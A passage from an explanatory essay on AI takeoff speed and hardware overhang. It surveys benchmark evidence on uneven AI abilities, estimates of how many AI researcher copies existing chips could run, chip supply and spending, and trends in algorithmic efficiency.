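| Median length in simulations | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Median year in which AI could automate all cognitive tasks | 2043 | 2034 |

Takeoff is shorter for two reasons. If AGI is only a modest distance beyond existing systems, the gap between 20% and 100% can't be very large. And if training AGI takes little compute, the largest training run will still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so developers can scale it up by using more of the existing chips instead of waiting for new ones. This room to scale up training is one kind of overhang. In the simulations, cutting the compute needed to train AGI by a factor of 100,000 shortens the median takeoff by only about 40%. If training AGI took less than about 10²⁸ FLOP, Davidson thought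 there might be too few chips to run enough AGIs to speed up research much, which would slow the step from AGI to superintelligence.

He acknowledged that the weakest part of the argument was its comparison of brain sizes, which treats intelligence as a single scale. AI might be much better suited to some tasks than to others, in which case it could do 20% of tasks long before it could do the rest. He expected it to do best where training data is plentiful, tasks are short, memory helps, mistakes do little harm, and checking an answer is easier than finding one.

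### Uneven systems

Three years later, that list describes AI better than any single position on a scale. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of the maths benchmark FrontierMath, and that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said AGI was here. The writer Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", according to Mowshowitz. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, cite a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis as an example of what AI can now do. They also find that models from several companies answer wrongly when shown a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

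METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, records how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. It had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay about the update, puts the newer pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling in under four months.

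According to the essay, this should slow down in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of compute spending. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt tasks and strengthen whatever led to success. As long as it makes up only a small share of the total, a company can multiply it by moving chips from other work instead of buying more. This looks like a small version of the reading group's key insight. The method gave developers a new use for hardware they already had, but it led to faster progress over a year or two rather than an abrupt jump to superintelligence.

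Time horizons are rough estimates. In March, METR (2026) estimated that different modelling choices might shorten the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The horizons are also based on a 50% success rate, which is low by an employer's standards, and a single number per model doesn't show which tasks the model fails.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models decide which experiment to run next, an ability that matters for takeoff. It set eight problems in AI development, each with a budget of 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, at least two to a problem, and the study compared each model with the best human attempt.

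The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to get equally good results (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person. Leading models' efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of computing time, had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

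Jaffe and Sherburn also found weaknesses in the models. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. None of 540 final submissions from the models contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the lack of new components reflects the problems or the 40-hour budget more than a gap between models and people.

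TasteVal gives everyone the problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose a good one. Anthropic tried to measure something closer to that with TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agreed with its preferred answers about 77% of the time. Models did worse, though the researchers, unlike the models, could discuss and revise their choices.

Epoch AI has tested models on complete tasks from its staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. In February 2026, a senior researcher there tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed every task. By October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong,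 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 reached about 82%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

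Kelly and colleagues tested simple questions instead. Their exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants. People typically needed about a minute per question. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. A stricter score counts a group only if a model answers all four variants correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. By that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%. Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

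This does not prove that models are less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one AI model had already got wrong, and nobody asked people to answer 16 times in a row. People answering a basic question once were right 90.8% of the time. If errors at that rate were independent, a person would get all 16 answers right only about a fifth of the time. The clearer finding is that people and models struggle with different things. Across a larger pool of candidate questions, people did worst on maths and reasoning and best on images, and the models showed the reverse pattern.

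### Short of compute or short of method

Giving a model more compute to run on, without retraining it, is one way to test whether more hardware would cure these weaknesses. On Kelly and colleagues' exam, the effect depends on the type of question. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its strict score on questions about maths and following rules from 55% to 98%, but its score on image questions only rose from 67% to 70%. Thinking for longer apparently doesn't help much if a model has misread a picture.

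The result is less certain for research judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, and it started writing down predictions and setting conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 at 53% higher cost, but the 95% interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. Even if the gain was real, it was only as large as the gain from about six weeks of ordinary progress between models.

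The effect of more training compute is harder to isolate, because a new model usually comes with new methods. But the leading models rank differently on different tests, which suggests that they aren't all short of the same thing. Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points on Epoch AI's work tasks, while Astra beat Fable by 19 points on the strict score in Kelly and colleagues' exam and by 28 on its image questions. Among the previous versions, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but behind it at software. These differences seem to reflect what each company trained its models to do. Such training takes compute too, so a company with more chips could work on more abilities at once, but it would still need to know how to teach them.

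That problem seems to be harder where answers are difficult to check. On four of their tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models, which then had to work out what counted as progress. Both models' efficiency fell by half or slightly more, although four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant. Hong describes similar weaknesses. Reinforcement learning requires a way to score attempts, and a proof or a program is much easier to score than the choice of a research question.

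From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the strict score on Kelly and colleagues' exam rose from 50% to 74%, and the average on Epoch's work tasks rose from 65% to about 82%. Mowshowitz reports that the newer model is also considerably cheaper to use and up to 30% faster. Price is an imperfect guide to how much hardware a model needs, but this improvement doesn't seem to have required more chips per copy. If developers fix the remaining weaknesses in the same way, they will be able to run the better model on the hardware already running the old one.

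## How many AI copies the available hardware could run

Training an AGI takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the chips used for training could run a great many copies.

The compute needed to run a model is usually counted per token, which is a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. It also reports that training xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest training runs with a public estimate, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose a developer uses that much compute to train an AGI in 100 days. Suppose also that the AGI needs 300 billion FLOP per token and processes half a million tokens to do one day of a researcher's work.

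- One copy's day of work takes 5 × 10⁵ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.
- The training chips perform 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 100 = 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day.
- The same chips could therefore run about 33 million copies.

A single copy would have to work for nine million years to do as much arithmetic as its training took. Training takes so much because the model processes trillions of tokens. Each token also takes about three times as much arithmetic in training as it does when the model is running, because the training software has to work out how to adjust the model's parameters.

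The figure of 33 million is somewhat high. Chips usually do less useful arithmetic per second when running a model than when training one, which might cut the number by half or more. A slower training run also needs fewer chips. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and if this run took nine months, its chips could run 12 million copies.

On the other hand, a developer has more chips than its final training run uses. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that such runs took about 10% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12% and 23%. Most of the rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Leading developers also have a second fleet of chips that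 serves their customers. (They rarely own either fleet. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).)

### An estimate of 20 million researchers

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated how many AI researchers one company could run. Their 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Tom Davidson and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. They start from the number of tokens that OpenAI's customer-serving chips can generate in a day, and divide it by the number needed for one day of research:

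10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

The 500,000 figure is the average number of tokens that models wrote in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million AI copies.

They took the method from Denain, Ho and Sevilla of Epoch AI, whose October 2025 estimate was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch estimated OpenAI's daily output in two ways. The first used the hardware running OpenAI's models, about 480,000 H100-equivalents (computing power equal to that many Nvidia H100 chips), which could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second used ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion messages a day, which together with business customers' use suggested 20 trillion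 tokens.

The conversion from tokens to workers was much less certain. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day, and by that measure OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

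More recent evidence on how people use AI points towards the lower end. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on AI, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. If a day of AI research takes that many tokens, Chan and colleagues' method gives 2 million researchers. Another weakness of the benchmark figure is that it counts what models wrote in a run whether or not the result was as good as an expert's.

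### If expert work costs 1,000 times as much

The range of 2 to 200 million allows for uncertainty about how many tokens a day of work takes. It doesn't cover the possibility that a model good enough to replace an expert would need much more compute to run, since Chan and colleagues assume compute needs similar to those of today's systems.

Each copy could need far more computation. A model that needed ten times as much computation per token and had to think for a hundred times as many tokens would use 1,000 times as much, and OpenAI could run 20,000 AI researchers instead of 20 million. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, comes to 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, nearly 600 times what a copy uses in the example above. Denain, Ho and Sevilla noted that dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a brain would give only about 100,000 workers.

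The next table shows the results for other multiples. The last column assumes that half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, or about 870,000 H100-equivalents, are running AI researchers, and that each H100-equivalent costs $2.50 an hour, as before.

| Cost of expert work, relative to today's models | AI researchers at one company | Rent per researcher per day |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 20 million | $3 |
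| 10 times | 2 million | $26 |
| 100 times | 200,000 | $260 |
| 1,000 times | 20,000 | $2,600 |
| 10,000 times | 2,000 | $26,000 |

Even at 1,000 times the cost, the AI researchers would outnumber the combined staff of all the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 10,000. Each AI researcher would cost about as much as a very well-paid human one. At 10,000 times the cost, the first AGI would be expensive and of little practical use, like the lone supercomputer at the start of the report.

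There is some reason to expect AI to cost well under 1,000 times as much as a person for the same research. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test of choosing experiments, which AI already does at expert level, an AI run cost about a thirtieth as much as a person's. The parts of research that AI can't yet do may prove much more expensive, but perhaps not for long. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a finding that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a 1,000-fold cost disadvantage would disappear in under three years.

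### What else needs the chips

All these estimates assume that the company switches all the chips that serve its customers to research, but those chips are already in use. Denain, Ho and Sevilla calculated that OpenAI could generate about as many tokens as it seemed to be generating. To run 20 million AI researchers, it would have to shut down ChatGPT and lose much of the income that pays for its chips. A company might do this for a few months if it thought superintelligence was close, but otherwise it would probably divert only some of the chips.

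The other large use of compute is research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and serving customers. AI copies doing research would need the research half for their experiments. If 20 million of them shared 870,000 H100-equivalents, there would be 23 copies per chip, whereas a human researcher at a leading company can use hundreds of chips. Moving chips from experiments to running more copies would leave each copy with even less compute for its experiments.

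Memory also limits the number of copies. To write each token, a chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with stored data about everything the copy has read so far. Copies running together can share a single fetch of the parameters, but each needs its own stored data, which grows as the text gets longer.

Epoch AI modelled how the length of each request affects the output speed of Kimi K2.6, a leading open model, running on the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. If each request contained 8,000 tokens of text, they could generate 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens, which is realistic for an AI that works on one project for hours, they could generate only 500 million tokens a second.

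The lower figure scales down to about 5 trillion tokens a day on the 870,000 H100-equivalents in the table, half of what Chan and colleagues assumed. OpenAI's best models are probably bigger than Kimi K2.6 and would generate fewer tokens on the same hardware. The estimate of 20 million copies therefore looks a few times too high for AI researchers that keep long projects in context, even if each needs only 500,000 tokens a day.

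*Heterogeneous Computing (2026)* adds that a chip can run out of room to store the notes, which leaves both its arithmetic units and its memory connections underused. Newer hardware is easing these problems. In a benchmark reported by the technology news site Forkast, Nvidia's GB300 system ran about 20 times as many AI agents per megawatt as the older H200. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

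Longer reasoning also reduces the number of copies. If an AI gets better answers by trying a problem 100 times and choosing the best attempt, the same hardware can run only a hundredth as many AI researchers. People already seem willing to pay for more reasoning, or at least for more AI work per person. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month.

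### Idle chips and busy ones

There may be plenty of idle old office computers but few idle AI chips, whereas early discussions of hardware overhang often pictured spare machines that could run the right program once someone wrote it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand, and Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while supply grew 3.4-fold. Anthropic has cut its customers' quotas during busy hours.

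So a developer that wants more copies than its own chips can run has to outbid other users of AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. The rest ran other companies' language models, image and video generators, scientific models, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

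If OpenAI somehow rented all of it, its computing power would rise seven- to tenfold. It could then run 140 to 200 million researchers instead of 20 million, or 140,000 to 200,000 instead of 20,000. That increase is large, but smaller than the thousandfold uncertainty about how much computing power expert work will need.

The running cost also determines how much of this hardware a developer could get. If running an AI researcher costs $3 a day, research is worth more than almost any other use of a chip, and the developer can outbid nearly everyone. If it costs $2,600 a day, an advertising company may well earn more from the same chip, at least until the AI researchers produce something very valuable.

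Transfers of this kind already happen. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its Colossus 1 data centre and part of another site to its competitor Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equalled a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI suspects that purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI explain why the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Bidding for most of the world's chips at once would presumably raise the price much more. Some owners also have contracts with other customers or would refuse to sell to a rival.

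### How quickly more hardware can arrive

After that, more copies require new chips. A developer with room in a data centre can install chips within weeks or months of delivery, but other companies have already ordered most of what factories will make in the near future. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total in use roughly tripled in 2025.

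Leading developers' compute has grown faster than the total because they have taken a larger share. OpenAI went from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, doubling about every six months. That is the fastest rate in the earlier table of headroom. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

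Large capital expenditure is funding this growth. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before. TrendForce forecasts that nine cloud companies will spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

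These companies are starting to spend more than they earn. According to a broker's note on the Chinese investor site 中金在线 (2026), three of the four American giants had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, because their cash spending on equipment had doubled in a year while cash from operations rose by a tenth. They can still borrow, and finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers, according to a case study of Anthropic listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

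Chip factories could also make more AI chips by switching from other products. Greenblatt and Mallen, two AI safety researchers, pointed out that AI chips accounted for only about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. Converting the lines that make phone chips and other processors could therefore have raised AI chip output nearly sevenfold without a new factory, which takes years to build. But their figure seems to date from early 2025. If AI's use of TSMC's advanced lines has since grown by 70% a year, in step with spending, it now takes up over 40% of the same capacity, and converting the rest would little more than double output.

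The chips also need buildings and electricity. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is very fast for construction but slow compared with a takeoff that lasts months. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. AI as a whole draws tens of gigawatts, so ten times as much hardware would need hundreds of gigawatts, or somewhat less if newer chips are more efficient.

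A company that developed AGI tomorrow could reassign its own chips within days and rent many more over the following months. The world's total supply of chips would take a year or more to grow by a large amount. AI might eventually speed up chip design and production, but not in the first few months.

### Would early AGI leave more room to grow?

The number of AGI copies could grow faster if AGI arrives early, because its developer may have spent very little by later standards. Once the developer can show investors a working AGI, it can raise much more money and acquire a far larger share of the world's chips. A developer that reaches AGI late, after years of record spending, has already used up most of its room to expand in this way. Shulman and Sandberg instead expected an early AGI to spread slowly because hardware would be scarce.

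A hypothetical example shows how both sides can be partly right. If the first AGI arrives early, the world's AI chips could run 1,000 copies of it, and its developer has 1% of those chips. The developer starts with 10 copies and could reach 1,000, a 100-fold increase, by outbidding everyone else for chips. If AGI arrives later, there is 100 times as much hardware, and the developer has half of it. That developer starts with 50,000 copies and can at most double that number. The early developer can increase its copies by a much larger factor, but the late developer starts with 50 times as many as the early one could run without new chips.

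Which case is more sudden therefore depends on how many copies it takes to speed up research dramatically. If 1,000 are enough, the early developer could rent the hardware within months, and scarcity would delay it only briefly. If it takes 50,000, the early developer has to wait for factories to make more hardware.

The usual reply to the objection is that money can't instantly produce chips or electricity. The years after ChatGPT's release are the closest thing to a test of this. Investors suddenly wanted far more AI hardware in 2023, when AI was still a small part of the chip industry. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in a year. There was room to spend more, but a sixfold rise in a year is far less than a hundredfold rise in a few months. Supply has since become tighter. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026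 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

How much a developer could increase its spending depends on how much it already spends. The following table compares larger budgets with the world's annual capital spending on AI, which Epoch AI expected to approach $1 trillion in 2026. The comparison is rough because developers mostly rent their hardware, while capital spending buys equipment that lasts for years.

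| Developer's yearly spending on compute | Ten times as much, as a share of world AI investment | A hundred times as much |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.1% | 1% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 100% |
| $50 billion | 50% | 500% |

The objection is strong for a company that spends less than about $1 billion a year. A hundredfold increase would take at most a tenth of the world's AI investment, which a rich government or technology company could pay for. For a company that spends $10 billion, a tenfold increase is plausible but a hundredfold one isn't. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion in 2026, and even a tenfold increase on that would take half of the world's AI investment. The reply is therefore stronger for the companies most likely to build AGI soon. The objection still applies to a small company that finds a much cheaper method, or to a large one whose AGI needs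 only a small part of its chips.

Anthropic and OpenAI may not be able to keep increasing their compute faster than the rest of the world for long. If they together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples, Epoch AI calculates that they will have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. They could then grow only as fast as the world makes chips. World spending on AI compute is already almost 1% of the world's annual output, and Epoch AI thinks fourfold annual growth could continue past that point only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy.

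## How better software reduces the hardware needed

Chip factories need a year or more to add much to the world's computing power, but better software can get more out of existing chips. Every gain in efficiency raises headroom because each human-level system then needs less compute.

To model the pace of progress, Chan and colleagues assume that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, so the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 2^(12/4.5), or about 6.3, each year. Suppose that training an AGI takes 100 times as much compute as any developer can afford, and that affordable compute doubles every two years. Developers would have to wait about 13 years if the software stayed the same, but about two years if the compute needed also fell 6.3-fold a year.

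Such gains could continue after AGI arrives. Suppose the first system barely fits on its developer's hardware, so headroom is 1. The compute needed to run each copy doesn't necessarily fall as fast as the compute needed for training. As a rough rule, tripling a model's size multiplies its training compute by nine and its running compute by three, so cutting training compute 6.3-fold a year would cut running compute 2.5-fold a year. After three years at that pace, the same hardware could run 16 copies, or about 250 if running compute fell as fast as training compute. Neither figure includes any speed-up from AI doing the research itself.

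### Champion-level chess on a 1994 desktop

Chess programs, or engines, have ratings going back decades, and some modern ones can still run on very slow processors, so researchers can measure how much better old computers could have played with later software. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional engines, and both slowed-down versions of itself and older engines, which he used to calibrate the ratings. To imitate a slower computer, he limited how many positions the program could examine in a game. He then used old speed tests to convert each limit into a processor speed and an approximate year.

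On 2019 hardware, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400. Its rating fell to 2,850, the level of world champion Garry Kasparov, when it was slowed to 68 million instructions per second. A 486 processor introduced in 1994 could run 70 million. With the right program, an ordinary desktop computer could have played at Kasparov's level three years before IBM's Deep Blue beat him using 480 special-purpose chess chips. In a follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke put Stockfish 8 at about 3,000 on a 1997 desktop. He estimated the largest gap between old and new engines at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

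AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that beating Kasparov in one match didn't prove that Deep Blue would have had a higher rating. In the Swedish Chess Computer Association's records, the best program didn't overtake the best human rating until 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 and Kasparov 2851. By that measure, champion-level chess software arrived about 12 years after the hardware that could have run it. If affordable compute doubled every two years, headroom had reached a factor of 64 by then. This figure is rough, because the two sets of ratings may not be strictly comparable and Hippke's dates could be off by up to two years.

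In 2021 Paul Christiano asked the reverse question of how much compute an old engine would need to match a modern one. Little evidence was available. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports finding a large rating list, but it had no old engines running on modern machines. The list included Fritz 5.32, a program from 1997, only on an old computer.

The two tests could give different results. An old engine might fail to use most of the extra computing power, while a new engine on an old computer might have too little power to benefit from its better methods. Hippke found signs of the second problem. The gap between old and new software shrank on computers older than the 486, because a very slow machine can't do much with any program. He guessed that future engines would never gain more than a thousandfold on a 486.

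AGI may not follow the same pattern. Stockfish 8 finds its moves mainly by searching through possible continuations and needs little memory. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network as today's leading AI systems do, lost more strength on slow processors and needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000. A larger network might not fit in an old computer's memory. The experiment also measured only the compute needed to run a finished engine. Stockfish's developers had modern computers, and nobody knows whether they could have found the same methods in 1994.

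### How fast language models are getting cheaper

Outside chess, researchers usually measure software progress by tracking how much compute it takes to reproduce an ability that was once state of the art. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet's performance with 1/44 of the training compute, which means efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times as efficient.

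The estimated pace of software progress depends heavily on which ability researchers choose to measure. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed that this estimate might vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one. An older method can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, so newer methods appear to save less.

Another problem with language models is that tests quickly become too easy, so models from different years rarely have scores on the same ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical model to put many tests and language models on a single scale, and is the source of the 4.5-month doubling time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety institute MIRI, gives a much higher estimate for 2023 to 2025. Anson Ho collected these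 and other results in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and added a guess of his own. The ranges in the table are of different kinds, but all are wide.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in training efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
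| Anson Ho's overall guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are wide partly because companies publish little about their training runs and partly because some companies are more efficient than others. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as a month of progress would imply that efficiency was rising 5¹²-fold, or over 200 million-fold, a year. A reader of the LessWrong version of the MIRI post raised a similar objection to its estimate, which depends on including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute.

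Some of the measured progress also comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's ability and needed only 3% of its training compute. Distillation requires an existing model to learn from, so it can't reduce the hardware needed for the first AGI. It could reduce the hardware needed to run later copies soon afterwards, though perhaps by less than the 3% figure suggests. DistilBERT had only 40% fewer parameters than the larger model, so it probably saved much less compute in running than in training.

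Prices give more direct evidence about running costs. In Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* (2025), Cottier and colleagues tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match a given score on six benchmarks. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 cost 12 cents and did better on the same PhD-level science questions.

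Software has reduced the need for hardware by less than these prices have fallen. Chips also became cheaper, and companies may have accepted lower profits, though Cottier and colleagues found no clear evidence of that. Some developers may have trained their models to do well on the benchmarks, which would make a cheap model look more capable than it is. The fastest price falls all began after January 2024, so they may not last.

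Gundlach and others tried to isolate the contribution of software in a separate paper, *Price of Progress*. They looked only at open models, whose prices are less affected by competition, and divided out the falling price of hardware. This left an improvement of about threefold a year, according to Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). If an AGI costs 1,000 times too much to run, software improvements at this rate would take more than six years to close the gap on existing chips, compared with under two years at the median 50-fold yearly fall in prices.

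### Gains that need large computers

Efficiency gains as fast as Ho's estimate of tenfold a year are hard to explain. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would use compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho suggests two explanations: better training data, and improvements that save more compute in larger training runs.

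Beren Millidge argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that better data accounts for most of the gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models with published methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. In their largest runs, of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and the newer methods 3.7-fold. Together, they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the whole period, which is far slower than the estimates in the table. However, Patel and Han evaluated the models on fairly easy tests, and they didn't examine artificial training data or the later stages of training, where much recent progress has come from.

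*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), provides the best evidence for the second explanation. The researchers tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Epoch AI's 2024 study had found between 2012 and 2023. They started with a small modern transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the newer components reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it 7.9-fold. When they added estimates from other papers for improvements they hadn't tested, the total for small training runs was still below 100-fold.

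They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. It was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a network's error, apart from a part that no amount of training can remove, falls in proportion to *C*^(−*a*) with the old design and *C*^(−*b*) with the new one, where *C* is training compute. The new design then saves a factor proportional to

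*C*^(1 − *a*/*b*)

If *b* equals *a*, the saving is the same at every scale. If *b* is 1.5 times *a* (an invented figure), multiplying compute by 1,000 makes the saving ten times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as a representative training run for 2023:

- The switch from LSTMs to early transformers saved a factor of 352.
- A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text saved a further factor of 3.7.
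- All the other improvements they counted saved a factor of 2.6.

Together, the items multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold, or roughly 2.1-fold a year, and the first two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would have brought in ten years.

Someone with a small machine in 2023 couldn't use most of the 22,000-fold gain, because most of it appears only in training runs far larger than such a machine could do. This weakens the idea that small computers could do far more if they were programmed more cleverly. The idea holds up better for large data centres, which can do training runs at the scale where the newer methods work best. Once someone has trained a good model there, smaller machines may also be able to run it.

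Scale dependence also makes past rates of efficiency improvement a poor guide to what would happen after AGI arrived on a fixed stock of chips. Between 2012 and 2023, developers kept increasing their training compute, so the same few ideas gave them larger and larger savings. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger models that all use one modern design. The models' efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as only weak evidence against projecting past progress forward, because other improvements might not depend on scale.

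That caution is reasonable because, as Ho points out, the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure for 2023 is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. There are also signs of rapid progress without larger training runs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scores far higher on a test of general knowledge. Ho estimates the gain at two- to fivefold a year, though some of it may come from training data that larger models helped to write. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on faster chips. But according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, DeepSeek's most effective techniques also work best at large scale.

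### A brain-like method on a gaming chip

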